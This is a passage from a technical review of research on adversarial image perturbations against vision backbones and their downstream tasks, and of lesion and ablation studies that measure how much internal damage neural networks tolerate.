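Their objective is the *cosine similarity* between clean and altered features, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The search makes it as low as possible. Before comparing, Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average feature vector of a set of training images:

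cos(*z*′ − *μ*, *z* − *μ*)

Here *z* stands for the clean features, *z*′ for the altered ones and *μ* for the average. Without the subtraction, a large component common to all images can hide differences between them. For instance, the feature vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The correction made only a modest difference in the experiments. On the MAE backbone, for example, it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

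To compare attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues fixed the quality of the altered images at a *peak signal-to-noise ratio* of 40 decibels. This ratio is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel value. At 40 decibels the MSE is 6.5, so a typical pixel value changes by about 2.5 of its 255 levels. The older studies allowed changes of up to 16 levels, which can lower the ratio to 24 decibels and make typical changes about six times as large.

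They then defined the *relative efficiency* of a task-agnostic attack as the harm it does divided by the harm done by an attack made for that task:

relative efficiency = 100 × (score after task-agnostic attack − clean score) / (score after task-specific attack − clean score)

A relative efficiency of 0% means no harm, and 100% means as much harm as the task-specific attack. For example, one perturbation lowered a segmenter's mean IoU from 81.4 to 11.6, a drop of 69.8, while an attack on the segmentation loss lowered it to 9.2, a drop of 72.2. The perturbation's relative efficiency is 69.8/72.2, or 97%. Values can exceed 100% because the task-specific attack may not find the worst perturbation.

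The main comparison uses the smallest version of the DINOv2 backbone, with one head for classification and one for segmentation. Relative efficiencies are in brackets, including those of each task-specific attack when applied to the other task.

| Perturbation computed from | Classification accuracy | Segmentation, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9% (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
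| Patch tokens | 0.1% (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0% (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
| Classification loss | 0.0% (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6% (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |

These results strongly support the small-damage claim within one backbone. The perturbations from patch tokens were made without any information about either head, yet they were as harmful as an attack on the classifier's own loss and nearly as harmful as an attack on the segmenter's. A larger version of DINOv2 gave similar results. Ordinary distortions did far less harm. The smaller network's accuracy was 94.5% after blurring and 95.8% after heavy JPEG compression. The study includes no test with random noise of the same size, but the results for blurring and compression make it unlikely that the networks are simply fragile to any small change.

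Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks carry over poorly to other tasks. Their figures support this for the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy at 40.6%, but hardly for the classification attack, whose relative efficiency on segmentation was 85%, about the same as that of the class-token attack.

The scoring method may explain part of that 85%. In four of the six example pictures, the classification attack left the object's outline nearly intact and changed only its class. A good outline with the wrong label earns no credit, as with the misnamed dog in the sign-flip study, so the two tasks may be failing together because both require the correct class.

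The results varied more across the 18 backbones. Averaged over classification and segmentation, feature-level attacks were nearly as harmful as task-specific ones overall, and they harmed small models more than large ones. Pulfer and colleagues attribute this to small models having fewer features. On two model families, I-JEPA and MAE, feature-level attacks did significantly less harm than task-specific ones.

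### Retrieval, captions and questions

Measuring the relative efficiency of the feature-level attack requires comparing it with a task-specific attack, which Pulfer and colleagues ran only for classification and segmentation. For their other tasks, they report scores before and after the feature-level attack, all at 40 decibels.

| Task | Backbone | Score | Clean | Attacked | Relative reduction |
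|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image retrieval, easy searches | DINOv2, smallest | Mean AP | 82.1 | 0.6 | 99% |
| Image retrieval, easy searches | DINOv2, largest | Mean AP | 85.2 | 7.4 | 91% |
| Captioning | SigLIP | CIDEr | 131.4 | 16.4 | 88% |
| Yes/no questions | SigLIP | Accuracy | 95.9% | 76.0% | 21% |
| Number questions | SigLIP | Accuracy | 72.5% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Other questions | SigLIP | Accuracy | 76.9% | 41.6% | 46% |

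The near-total collapse in retrieval, the task of finding other pictures of the same building, is impressive but weak evidence of generality. A retrieval system ranks pictures by the similarity of their features, so an attack that minimises similarity to the clean features is already close to an attack on the task itself. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses feature similarity as the task-specific loss for retrieval.

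Captioning and question answering are better tests because a large language model has to turn the features into an answer. The system, PaliGemma, combines such a model with a backbone called SigLIP. Its captions stayed fluent but often didn't match the image. For example, it described two black swans on a pond as some objects on a surface with a wall behind them. CIDEr, the captioning score, measures agreement with captions that people wrote.

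Question answering degraded much less. On yes/no questions, where guessing scores about 50%, the attack removed 43% of the system's advantage over guessing. The rest may have survived because the language model can often guess the answer from the question alone, or because the altered features still carry some of the information needed to answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require scores for the same questions without any image.

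The follow-up study repeated the attack on PaliGemma, with no pixel changing by more than 3 levels. Accuracy on the third group of questions fell from 77.1% to 51.8%, and to 32.7% with a more elaborate search that averages over many transformed copies of the image. Belousov and colleagues also found that the damage is easy to undo when the attacker has not planned for it. Blurring the attacked images raised accuracy from 51.8% to 66.3%, close to the 66.9% for blurred clean images. For retrieval, blurring raised the mean AP from 0.5 to 81.6.

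In the older RetinaNet experiment, by contrast, neither JPEG compression nor a median filter restored the detector's AP when pixels could change by up to 16 levels. The filters and networks also differ between the experiments, so the size of the perturbation may not be the only reason for the different results.

### Feature change and loss on two tasks

In one experiment, Pulfer and colleagues measured features as well as scores, which makes it relevant to the common-cause claim. They computed perturbations from each of the 12 layers of the small DINOv2 network, once using the class token and once using the patch tokens. For all 24 perturbations, they recorded classification accuracy, mean IoU, and the cosine similarity between the clean and altered class tokens in the last layer.

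Lower similarity generally went with lower scores on both tasks, as expected if the common-cause claim is true, but the relationship is loose. Four of the perturbations produced a similarity of 0.5, and accuracy after them ranged from 56.6% to 82.4%. The perturbation computed from the class token in the last layer lowered similarity to −0.8 and left accuracy at 7.5%. The one computed from the class token in the layer before lowered similarity only to about zero, but accuracy was almost the same, at 6.2%. Beyond some point, turning the class token further from its original direction seems to do no additional harm to this classifier.

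Pulfer and colleagues' attack on DINOv2 worked best when it targeted the last layers and worst when it targeted the middle ones. A class-token perturbation computed from the sixth layer left accuracy at 91.1%. In VGG-16, however, Lu and colleagues found that attacking the middle layers worked best. The two results may be compatible, because Pulfer and colleagues attacked a backbone whose last layer feeds the heads directly, whereas Lu and colleagues needed a distortion that would carry over to other networks. Lu and colleagues argue that networks have more in common in their earlier features. Another attack on DINOv2, in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), affects tasks differently depending on which parts of the attention layers it targets.

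### When the target has different weights

Two systems can share a backbone by having the same design or, more strictly, the same weights, and the distinction is important. Pulfer and colleagues adapted each of three backbones to ImageNet in two ways, then attacked the adapted versions with perturbations computed on the originals. LoRA keeps the original weights and adds small trainable corrections, while full fine-tuning lets all the weights change.

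| Backbone | Accuracy under attack, frozen | With LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The study doesn't give the fine-tuned networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so some damage may remain, but it must be far smaller than before fine-tuning. A perturbation that ruins a frozen backbone can thus be nearly harmless to a fine-tuned version of it.

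Transfer between separately trained backbones was also weak at 40 decibels. It was somewhat more likely between models of the same family, but Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern. They then lowered the image quality to 32 decibels, which makes typical pixel changes about two and a half times as large, and computed perturbations on a backbone called iBOT. The basic feature-level attack reduced iBOT's accuracy to 0.1% but DINOv2's only to 85.5%, compared with about 90% on clean images. With the more elaborate search from the PaliGemma experiment, the feature-level attack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 39.2%. An attack on the classification loss with the same search reduced it to 42.1%, so the choice of objective made little difference here.

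The size of the perturbation probably explains much of the contrast with the older studies, in which images altered for VGG-16 ruined the performance of networks with quite different designs. Those studies allowed much larger pixel changes, and their targets were mostly convolutional networks with ImageNet-style training. They are evidence of a general weakness to fairly strong perturbations, but not of a general weakness to the very slight ones that are enough when the target shares weights with the network the images were altered for.

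*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) found that transfer can also be lopsided. Its targets are classifiers that use frozen backbones to tell real photographs from computer-generated images. Perturbations transferred between CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and Swin, a vision transformer, about 56% of the time, but from either of them to DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 succeeded against CLIP 31% of the time and against Swin 28%. This asymmetry suggests that the backbones don't all have the same weak points.

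### Detection in recent experiments

Pulfer and colleagues suspected that their perturbations would also harm detectors, but neither they nor the follow-up on PaliGemma reported detection scores. Recent studies that include detection give mixed results.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report the clearest numbers in *Bridging the Task Gap*. They compared CLIP with DenseCLIP, whose detector has a backbone initialized with CLIP's weights and fine-tuned for detection. The alterations changed no pixel by more than 8 levels. For CLIP, they measured how often it ranked the correct caption first for an image, and for DenseCLIP, average precision (AP).

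| Perturbation computed on | CLIP, correct caption first | DenseCLIP, AP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.2% | 24.0 |
| CLIP | 0.1% | 20.3 |
| DenseCLIP detector | 42.1% | 0.0 |
| Both, with a combined loss | 39.1% | 0.0 |
| Detector first, then CLIP | 0.2% | 5.1 |

Each network's performance collapsed under its own perturbation and barely changed under the other's. This agrees with the fine-tuning results of Pulfer and colleagues and extends them to detection. Most of these attacks use the networks' outputs, so they do not directly test feature-level objectives. One comparison method, which Liu and colleagues call dispersion amplification, presumably acts on features, but it did no better. It cut the detector's AP to 0.02 but left CLIP at 42.3%.

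The last row of the table is the best evidence for the other side. When Liu and colleagues attacked the detector first and then adjusted the perturbation against CLIP, the same altered pictures badly damaged both. So small changes that harm both networks exist, but the search found them only by using both networks. Adding the two losses together failed because the detector's loss dominated. A perturbation can therefore be general without being easy to find from one network's features.

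*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives more support to a general mechanism. It tested perturbations on six object detectors and five instance segmenters. The perturbations transferred between models of similar architecture regardless of task. They also transferred between backbones of the same type but different depth, and less well between different architectures. The study concludes that the backbone matters more for transfer than the task does. However, box detection and instance segmentation are similar tasks, and both require predicting the correct class, so this is a narrower test than measuring transfer between a detector and a captioning system.

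*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks within a single vision-language model. Its perturbations are designed to make the model identify one kind of object as another. In its examples, the caption, the object's location, the label for a region and the detected objects all changed consistently. This suggests that the attack alters something the tasks share, but the examples are only illustrations, and the model's tasks have more in common than separately trained heads on a frozen backbone would. A fairly simple experiment is still missing. It would compute a perturbation only from the features of a frozen backbone and measure its effect on a detector, a segmenter and a classifier that all use that backbone.

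## The case that networks tolerate most internal damage

Most damage inside a network doesn't make it fail, so disrupting features isn't enough on its own to cause failure. Many image classifiers kept working after 100,000 random sign flips. Other researchers have gone much further, zeroing half the weights in a layer, deleting whole layers, and replacing trained layers with random numbers, often with only a small loss of accuracy and no retraining.

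Researchers call these experiments lesion or ablation studies, terms borrowed from brain research. The best-known ones date from 2016 to 2019 and used convolutional networks that are now old. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeated parts of them on vision transformers, including large foundation models.

### Removing weights at random

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked mainly with AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier from 2012. They set a random half of the weights to zero in one layer at a time, then measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The intact network scores 79.1%.

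| Damaged convolutional layer | Weights in the layer | Top-5 accuracy with half of them removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35,000 | 26.9% |
| Second | 307,000 | 60.7% |
| Third | 885,000 | at least 70.8% |
| Fourth | 664,000 | at least 70.8% |
| Fifth | 442,000 | at least 70.8% |

Removing about 17,000 weights from the first layer did far more harm than removing about 440,000 from the third, so the number of weights removed is a poor predictor of the harm. The higher layers also tolerated noise. Accuracy fell by less than 6% when Cheney and colleagues added random noise to every weight in one of these layers, with the same spread as the layer's own weights. VGG-16 gave similar results, although its second layer was unexpectedly robust.

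In AlexNet, removing whole filters did more harm than removing the same number of weights scattered across all the filters. In the higher convolutional layers, scattered removals had little effect until a large share of the weights was gone, whereas accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of filters removed. A filter that has lost half its weights can probably still detect much the same pattern, but deleting a filter removes its feature. AlexNet therefore seems to have more redundancy within its filters than between them.

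The first layer had little tolerance of either kind. AlexNet lost over 70% of its accuracy when 30% of that layer's filters were removed. This may be partly because damage there alters the input to every later layer. But if that were the only reason, the third layer should be clearly more fragile than the fifth, and the experiments showed little difference between them. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a higher layer can use several overlapping features from the layer below, while the first layer has only pixels as input.

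### What a skip connection preserves

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers or blocks from two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A 15-layer VGG network fell to chance accuracy no matter which layer they deleted. A 110-layer residual network's accuracy hardly changed when they deleted any one block, except for a modest drop with the few blocks that shrink the feature maps.

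In a VGG network, each layer's output is the next layer's only input. A residual network consists of blocks that add something to their input *x* instead of replacing it:

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*)

A residual block computes *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*), so deleting *f* leaves *y* = *x*. The skip connection still passes on the features from earlier blocks unchanged, and only this block's contribution is missing.

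Since the image can go through or around each of the 54 blocks, the network contains 2⁵⁴ routes from input to output. Deleting ten random blocks leaves 2⁴⁴, about one in a thousand. (The paper's figure of one in a million is a mistake.) The error rate was still only around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing.

The same algebra also shows what a skip connection can't do. Suppose that damage turns *f* into some other function *g* instead of deleting it. The block's output is then

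*x* + *g*(*x*) = *y* + [*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)]

Skip connections protect a network much better against missing blocks than against corrupted ones. A skip connection carries a clean copy of the block's input forward, but later blocks receive only the sum of that copy and the block's output. Removing the block changes this sum by −*f*(*x*), which is only as large as the block's normal contribution, while a corrupted block can change it by much more. This may be why ResNet-50, which has skip connections around nearly all its layers, still lost 99.8% of its accuracy after two sign flips.

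In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a network, then reset one layer to its initial random weights or gave it new random weights, leaving the other layers unchanged. The table shows the average error rate after resetting one residual block to its initial weights. The averages exclude the first block in each stage, because its skip connection does not simply copy the input.

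| Network | CIFAR-10, intact | One block reset | ImageNet, intact | One block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 34.7% | 38.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 31.7% | 32.4% |

The deeper networks tolerated more damage, but tolerance fell on the harder dataset. In the small ResNet-18, many blocks that hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 mattered on ImageNet. Larger networks seem to have more expendable layers in other fields too, as *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) found for speech recognition. However, accuracy may understate the effect of a reset, since all the class probabilities can shift without changing the top answer. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) offers the useful alternative of comparing the full set of probabilities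 before and after randomizing a layer.

A network may tolerate losing any one of several blocks but not all of them together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all such blocks at once, the deeper ResNets performed badly. Resetting every other block worked much better, and by choosing carefully they could reset about half the layers.

Vision transformers also have skip connections, and recent experiments on them give similar results. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed a fifth of the 40 blocks in the largest DINOv2 backbone, and the network lost less than 1% of its ImageNet accuracy without any retraining. They found that the redundancy depends on the architecture and is greatest in DINOv2.

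This result is striking for a current foundation model, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. Viespoli and Nanni removed the blocks whose outputs were most similar to their inputs, which are the blocks that changed the features least. The experiment shows that some blocks contribute very little, but not that most damage is harmless.

Tolerance to missing layers also has a limit, which depends on training. *ADMN* (2025) removed more and more layers from a transformer trained on ImageNet:

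| Layers removed | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fine-tuned with random layers skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 75.4% |
| 6 | 33.9% | 69.8% |
| 7 | 13.7% | 66.7% |

The first five removals left gaps of one layer, but the sixth created a gap of three. This may partly explain the sudden drop, since resetting every other block in a ResNet also did much less damage than resetting all of them. The training method made an even bigger difference. A network trained with some of its layers left out kept most of its accuracy after losing seven.

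### Overlapping features

Experiments on single units bear more directly on the hypothesis because they remove the features themselves. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set units to zero in random order and measured how accuracy fell as they removed more. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster.

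The difference also appeared among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels. The five that performed best on new images tolerated the loss of units better than the five that performed worst. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network that has learned real regularities needs less of its capacity, so removing units at random is less likely to affect something important.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy can stay nearly the same while accuracy on particular classes falls sharply. When they removed a single unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfall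 scenes by 50 points.

The two sets of figures are consistent because the overall drop in accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Accuracy on some classes even rises slightly when a unit is removed, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also describes. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The network therefore tolerates the loss of almost any unit only if tolerance is judged by overall accuracy rather than by accuracy on particular classes.

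More recent work on transformers often removes attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that each combine information from different image patches. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) switched off 30% to 50% of the heads or feedforward units at random, and accuracy stayed high. This is better evidence of broad tolerance than the DINOv2 result because nobody chose the parts for being harmless.

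*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes similar redundancy in language models, with a few critical heads among many dispensable ones. One of its own examples fits this pattern less clearly, because removing any one of 17 of the 48 heads in a translation network caused a substantial loss.

### Whether later layers compensate

Later layers might also correct the damage, but in a network with fixed weights they can do so only in a limited sense. Transformers, for example, regularly rescale each token's features to a standard spread. If damage halves all of a token's features, the next rescaling largely removes the effect, but it can't restore a pattern that has become mixed with something else.

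A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that later layers don't tolerate arbitrary changes to their inputs. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, they could reset any layer after the first to its starting weights with little harm, but when they gave the same layer new random weights, accuracy fell to chance. Both versions of the layer mix their inputs at random, so neither is obviously better at preserving information. However, the remaining layers had trained alongside the original mixture and could presumably use only that one.

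Retraining after damage lets the surviving parts of a network adapt. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) rearranged the attention heads of SegFormer, a semantic segmentation network, so that 120 heads ran in 20 successive steps instead of 40. After recovery training, there was no measurable loss of quality. This shows that the task needs little of the original arrangement, but not that the network would tolerate the change without retraining.

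The measured damage also depends on what experimenters put in place of the features they remove. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less harm than setting them to their average values. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that in newer networks, zeroing can exaggerate how much the network depends on the removed content. Zeroing register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no image patch, lowered a DINOv2 network's mean IoU on segmentation from 72.3 to 64.1, but some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar zeros rather than from missing information.

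### Random damage in detectors

Most lesion studies use classifiers, but in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) damaged three object detectors. They zeroed small groups of attention weights, making 100 random selections at each level of damage, and scored the accuracy of the boxes and class labels separately.

In the oldest detector, DETR, the effect depended strongly on which part was damaged. The encoder, which processes the image features, was the most sensitive. Zeroing half of its attention weights lowered the box score from 70 to about 31 and the label score from 85 to about 56. The decoder, which turns those features into objects, has one kind of attention that links the predicted objects to the image and another that links them to each other. Zeroing half the weights lowered the box score by 26 points in the first kind and barely changed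 it in the second.

Zeroing 30% of the attention weights in a single encoder block changed the label score by about one point or less, so several blocks probably carry the same information about class. However, the label score is less strict than AP because it doesn't count detections that match no real object.

Deformable DETR, a later design that reads only a few selected positions in the image features, lost about half as much performance as DETR when Hütten and colleagues damaged its encoder. DINO (unrelated to the DINOv2 backbone), the newest of the three detectors, was the most resilient. Detectors thus also tolerate a good deal of random damage, although DETR clearly did not tolerate damage to half of its encoder weights.

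### Swapping a few channels

All these experiments damage a network in ways that no photograph could. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, instead used the feature changes that adversarial images cause. They ran a clean image and its adversarial version through a network's first layer, replaced some of the clean feature maps, or channels, with the adversarial ones, and passed the mixture to the remaining layers. They used only images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

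The main example was a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with 16 channels in its first layer. Swapping one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Swapping the three most harmful channels lowered it by 98%, almost as much as the full attack, but most of the 560 possible groups of three had little effect. Most groups of seven did serious harm, though a few did almost none.

In a larger network trained on a small subset of ImageNet, making 4 of the 32 first-layer channels adversarial removed more than half the accuracy. A classifier that just had to tell threes from sevens had serious accuracy losses only when nearly half of its 16 channels were adversarial.

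These results partly support both sides, because a handful of channels can account for nearly all the harm, but a network can also tolerate adversarial changes in most small groups of channels. The number of channels required also depends on the attack. When Coppola and Lee tried two other attacks on the same ResNet-20, they had to swap almost all the channels to cause a comparable loss.

They conclude that these attacks spread their effect across more channels. Another explanation is that both attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so the network barely misclassifies the image. A few clean channels may then be enough to restore the correct label. The channel ranking supports this explanation, because the groups that changed the output scores most were largely the same for all three attacks.

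Channels with larger filter weights also tended to be more harmful. This fits the sign-flip experiments, in which large early weights were good targets, but it complicates the idea that a few channels are special, because a filter with larger weights turns the same pixel change into a larger feature change. The harmful channels may simply be the ones that changed most. Testing this would require swapping in changes of equal size, which the study did not do.

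### How targeted damage changes the argument

Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that their small-damage claim concerns only well-placed damage. If weak points are rare, random damage should usually miss them. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points, whereas removing random units had almost no effect. That layer has 256 units, so ten random removals would include only 0.4 of those ten on average.

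For each image, Zhang and colleagues replaced a randomly chosen residual block of a small ResNet with random weights, and accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 89.5%. A strong adversarial attack on the intact network lowered its accuracy to 0.3%. Tolerance to heavy random damage evidently gives little protection against a slight change designed to cause errors.

The reply keeps the small-damage claim viable, but it is inconsistent with the simple idea that disrupting features makes a network fail. The unit-removal studies disrupted features directly, and overall accuracy often held up. Studies that damaged weights or layers mostly didn't measure how much the features changed. Networks may have tolerated some of that damage only because the features reached the later layers nearly intact, as they do when a skip connection bypasses a deleted block. Even so, the hypothesis now has to be limited to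 a few critical features, and to changes in them that the rest of the network can't compensate for.

A further difficulty is that researchers need a way to identify critical features before damaging them, or "critical" just means "harmful when damaged". A layer's position helps, since early layers were the most sensitive in AlexNet and in all three of Morcos and colleagues' networks. But ResNets have critical layers throughout, and DETR's predicted boxes suffered more from damage to encoder blocks in the deeper half. Weight size also helps in some networks, though damaging ShuffleNetV2's largest weights did no harm.

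The best clue to the effect of removing a late unit may be what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues used this information to predict which of 365 classes a unit's removal would hurt most, and were right for 39% of the units in networks they had not used to build the predictor. Across a whole layer, however, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation (about 0.22 in magnitude) between how strongly a unit prefers one class and the largest loss its removal causes to any class.

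The narrower hypothesis is also less obviously general. The bed unit is critical for recognizing bedrooms but irrelevant to waterfalls, so which late features are critical would depend on what the network has to recognize. Damage to an early edge filter can affect every class, because all the later features build on it. Given the lesion studies, a general weakness is therefore most plausible in the early layers of convolutional networks, where there is less redundancy to absorb the damage.

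## The case that the harm depends on task, data and architecture

Some results suggest that disrupting features harms networks, but that the harm varies too much in size and kind for one mechanism to explain it. Even Galil and colleagues, who see the same brittleness in detectors as in classifiers, describe a good mask with the wrong label and a missed object as distinct failure modes. Later experiments varied the data, architecture and task more deliberately.

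### Filtering fine detail out of three segmentation networks

Kashyap tested one kind of damage on three network designs, using two sets of medical images, one of bowel polyps and one of skin lesions. The designs were a convolutional network, a transformer, and a state-space network, which processes an image as a sequence and carries a running summary from one position to the next. After training, Kashyap filtered the fine spatial detail out of the feature maps throughout each network, without changing the weights. He also filtered the polyp images themselves at the same nominal cutoff. The table gives the relative reduction in Dice.

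| Network | Polyps, features filtered | Skin lesions, features filtered | Polyps, input filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 100% | 9.4% | 20.0% |
| State-space | 73.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Transformer | 30.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

This is heavy damage. Kashyap used a cutoff of 0.25, which probably means a quarter of the highest frequency that a feature map can hold. If so, an 8 by 8 map keeps only its average and the slowest wave in each direction, or 5 of its 64 frequency components. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether slight damage is enough. It is more relevant to the common-cause claim, because the same operation wiped out the convolutional network's score on polyps but lowered its score on skin lesions by less than a tenth.

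One possible reason is that a skin lesion is often a single dark patch, which a coarse map can still locate, while a polyp looks much like the bowel wall around it. Kashyap doesn't commit to an explanation, since the two datasets differ in both content and acquisition.

The comparison between datasets has some flaws. Kashyap scaled the convolutional network's input pixels differently for the two datasets, and he used a different implementation of the state-space network for skin lesions. He mentions no such change for the transformer, so its losses of 30.9% and 0.6% may be the fairest to compare. The difference between its average Dice losses on the two datasets has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.36, so chance variation among the test images can't explain the difference. But Kashyap trained each network with only one random seed, so the interval doesn't cover variation between training runs.

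The comparison between architectures is less reliable. The transformer's largest feature maps were 128 by 128, compared with 64 by 64 in the other two networks. A cutoff set relative to map size keeps detail twice as fine in the larger maps, so the transformer may have kept more of the image's detail.

Kashyap then filtered one stage at a time in the convolutional and state-space networks. On polyps, both were most sensitive at the second of their four encoder stages, where filtering lowered Dice by 0.54 and 0.19, respectively. On skin lesions, the most sensitive stage was the third in the convolutional network, with a drop of 0.04, and the first in the state-space network, with a drop of 0.01, which is too small to mean much. The sizes of the drops can't be compared between the two networks either, because one stage makes up a different share of each.

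So the weak stage changed with the data, but stayed in the early to middle encoder. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) found that, in a transformer that reconstructs a scene's geometry from several photographs, skipping a single middle layer hurt performance badly, while skipping early or late ones did little harm. In AlexNet, by contrast, the first layer was the most fragile.

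To find a property that would predict the losses, Kashyap also measured the share of each undamaged network's feature energy that lay in the highest frequencies. On polyps, networks with a smaller share lost more, but three networks would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the result is weak. On skin lesions, ranking by this share put the convolutional and state-space networks in the wrong order, though their losses were nearly equal.

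Training a network to handle filtered images did not make it more robust to filtered features. Kashyap trained the state-space network with Fourier augmentation, which varies the frequency content of the training images. This cut the loss from filtered polyp images from 6.2% to 1.1%, but he reports that the loss from filtered features stayed at 73.2%. A retrained network would be unlikely to match the old figure to the decimal, so the exact number may be unreliable. The result counts against the view that altered images and altered features expose the same weakness. It may also mean that the training prepared the network for mild damage and the feature filter was far harsher.

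Kashyap's single-author study used test sets of only 62 polyp images and 260 skin images. Its results are good evidence that the harm depends on the data and weaker evidence that it depends on the architecture. They can't show that the harm depends on the task, because all the networks did the same one.

### Attention and the final embedding

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) compared tasks in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. They altered images in two ways to disrupt a vision transformer's last layer, without using labels or task heads. One perturbation moves the *embedding*, the backbone's final output features, away from its value for the unaltered image. The other distorts *attention*, the weights that set how much each patch draws on every other patch, so that the network attends to patches it would normally ignore.

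In the table, higher attack success and depth error mean more harm, while higher values on the other scores mean less. The pixel limit is in brightness levels out of 255.

| Task and backbone | Pixel limit | Score | No attack | Embedding distorted | Attention distorted | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | 2 | Attack success | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 99.9% |
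| Captioning, CLIP ViT-L | 8 | CIDEr | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | – |
| Segmentation, small DINOv2 | 8 | Mean IoU | 42.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Segmentation, larger DINOv2 | 8 | Mean IoU | 45.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Depth, small DINOv2 | 8 | Error | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Depth, larger DINOv2 | 8 | Error | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 2.74 |

Distorting the embedding worked better on classification and retrieval, while distorting attention worked better on captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. Silva and colleagues argue that this is because classification depends on an overall summary of the image, so the relations between patches matter less, whereas depth estimation depends on those relations at every point.

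Related work on transformers makes this explanation plausible. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that partly separating the processing of the class token from that of the patch tokens improved segmentation and depth estimation, while performance on whole-image tasks stayed strong. If the two kinds of token have different functions, damage to one may not hurt every task equally.

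The reversal is not clear-cut, however, because the classification test allowed changes of 2 brightness levels while the others allowed 8, and the backbones also differed. Silva and colleagues also tested classification at 8 levels, attacking CLIP as it matched images to class names. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when they distorted the embedding and to 1.0% when they distorted attention. The embedding was still the better target, but by less than a percentage point, and this CLIP backbone was smaller than the one in the captioning test.

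Some of the other gaps are also small. On the small DINOv2 backbone, the depth errors after the two attacks were 1.44 and 1.50. Silva and colleagues give no error margins. On segmentation, the supposedly weaker embedding attack still cut the score by at least 90%.

The difference between segmentation and depth is stronger evidence, because both tests used the same kind of backbone and the same pixel limit. On segmentation, the attention attack on the small DINOv2 did as much harm as the task-specific attack, measured by relative efficiency. On depth, it did only 48% as much, and 39% on the larger backbone. Part of this difference may come from how the tasks are scored. Mean IoU can't fall below zero, so two attacks of quite different strength could both bring a segmenter close to zero, whereas depth error can keep growing.

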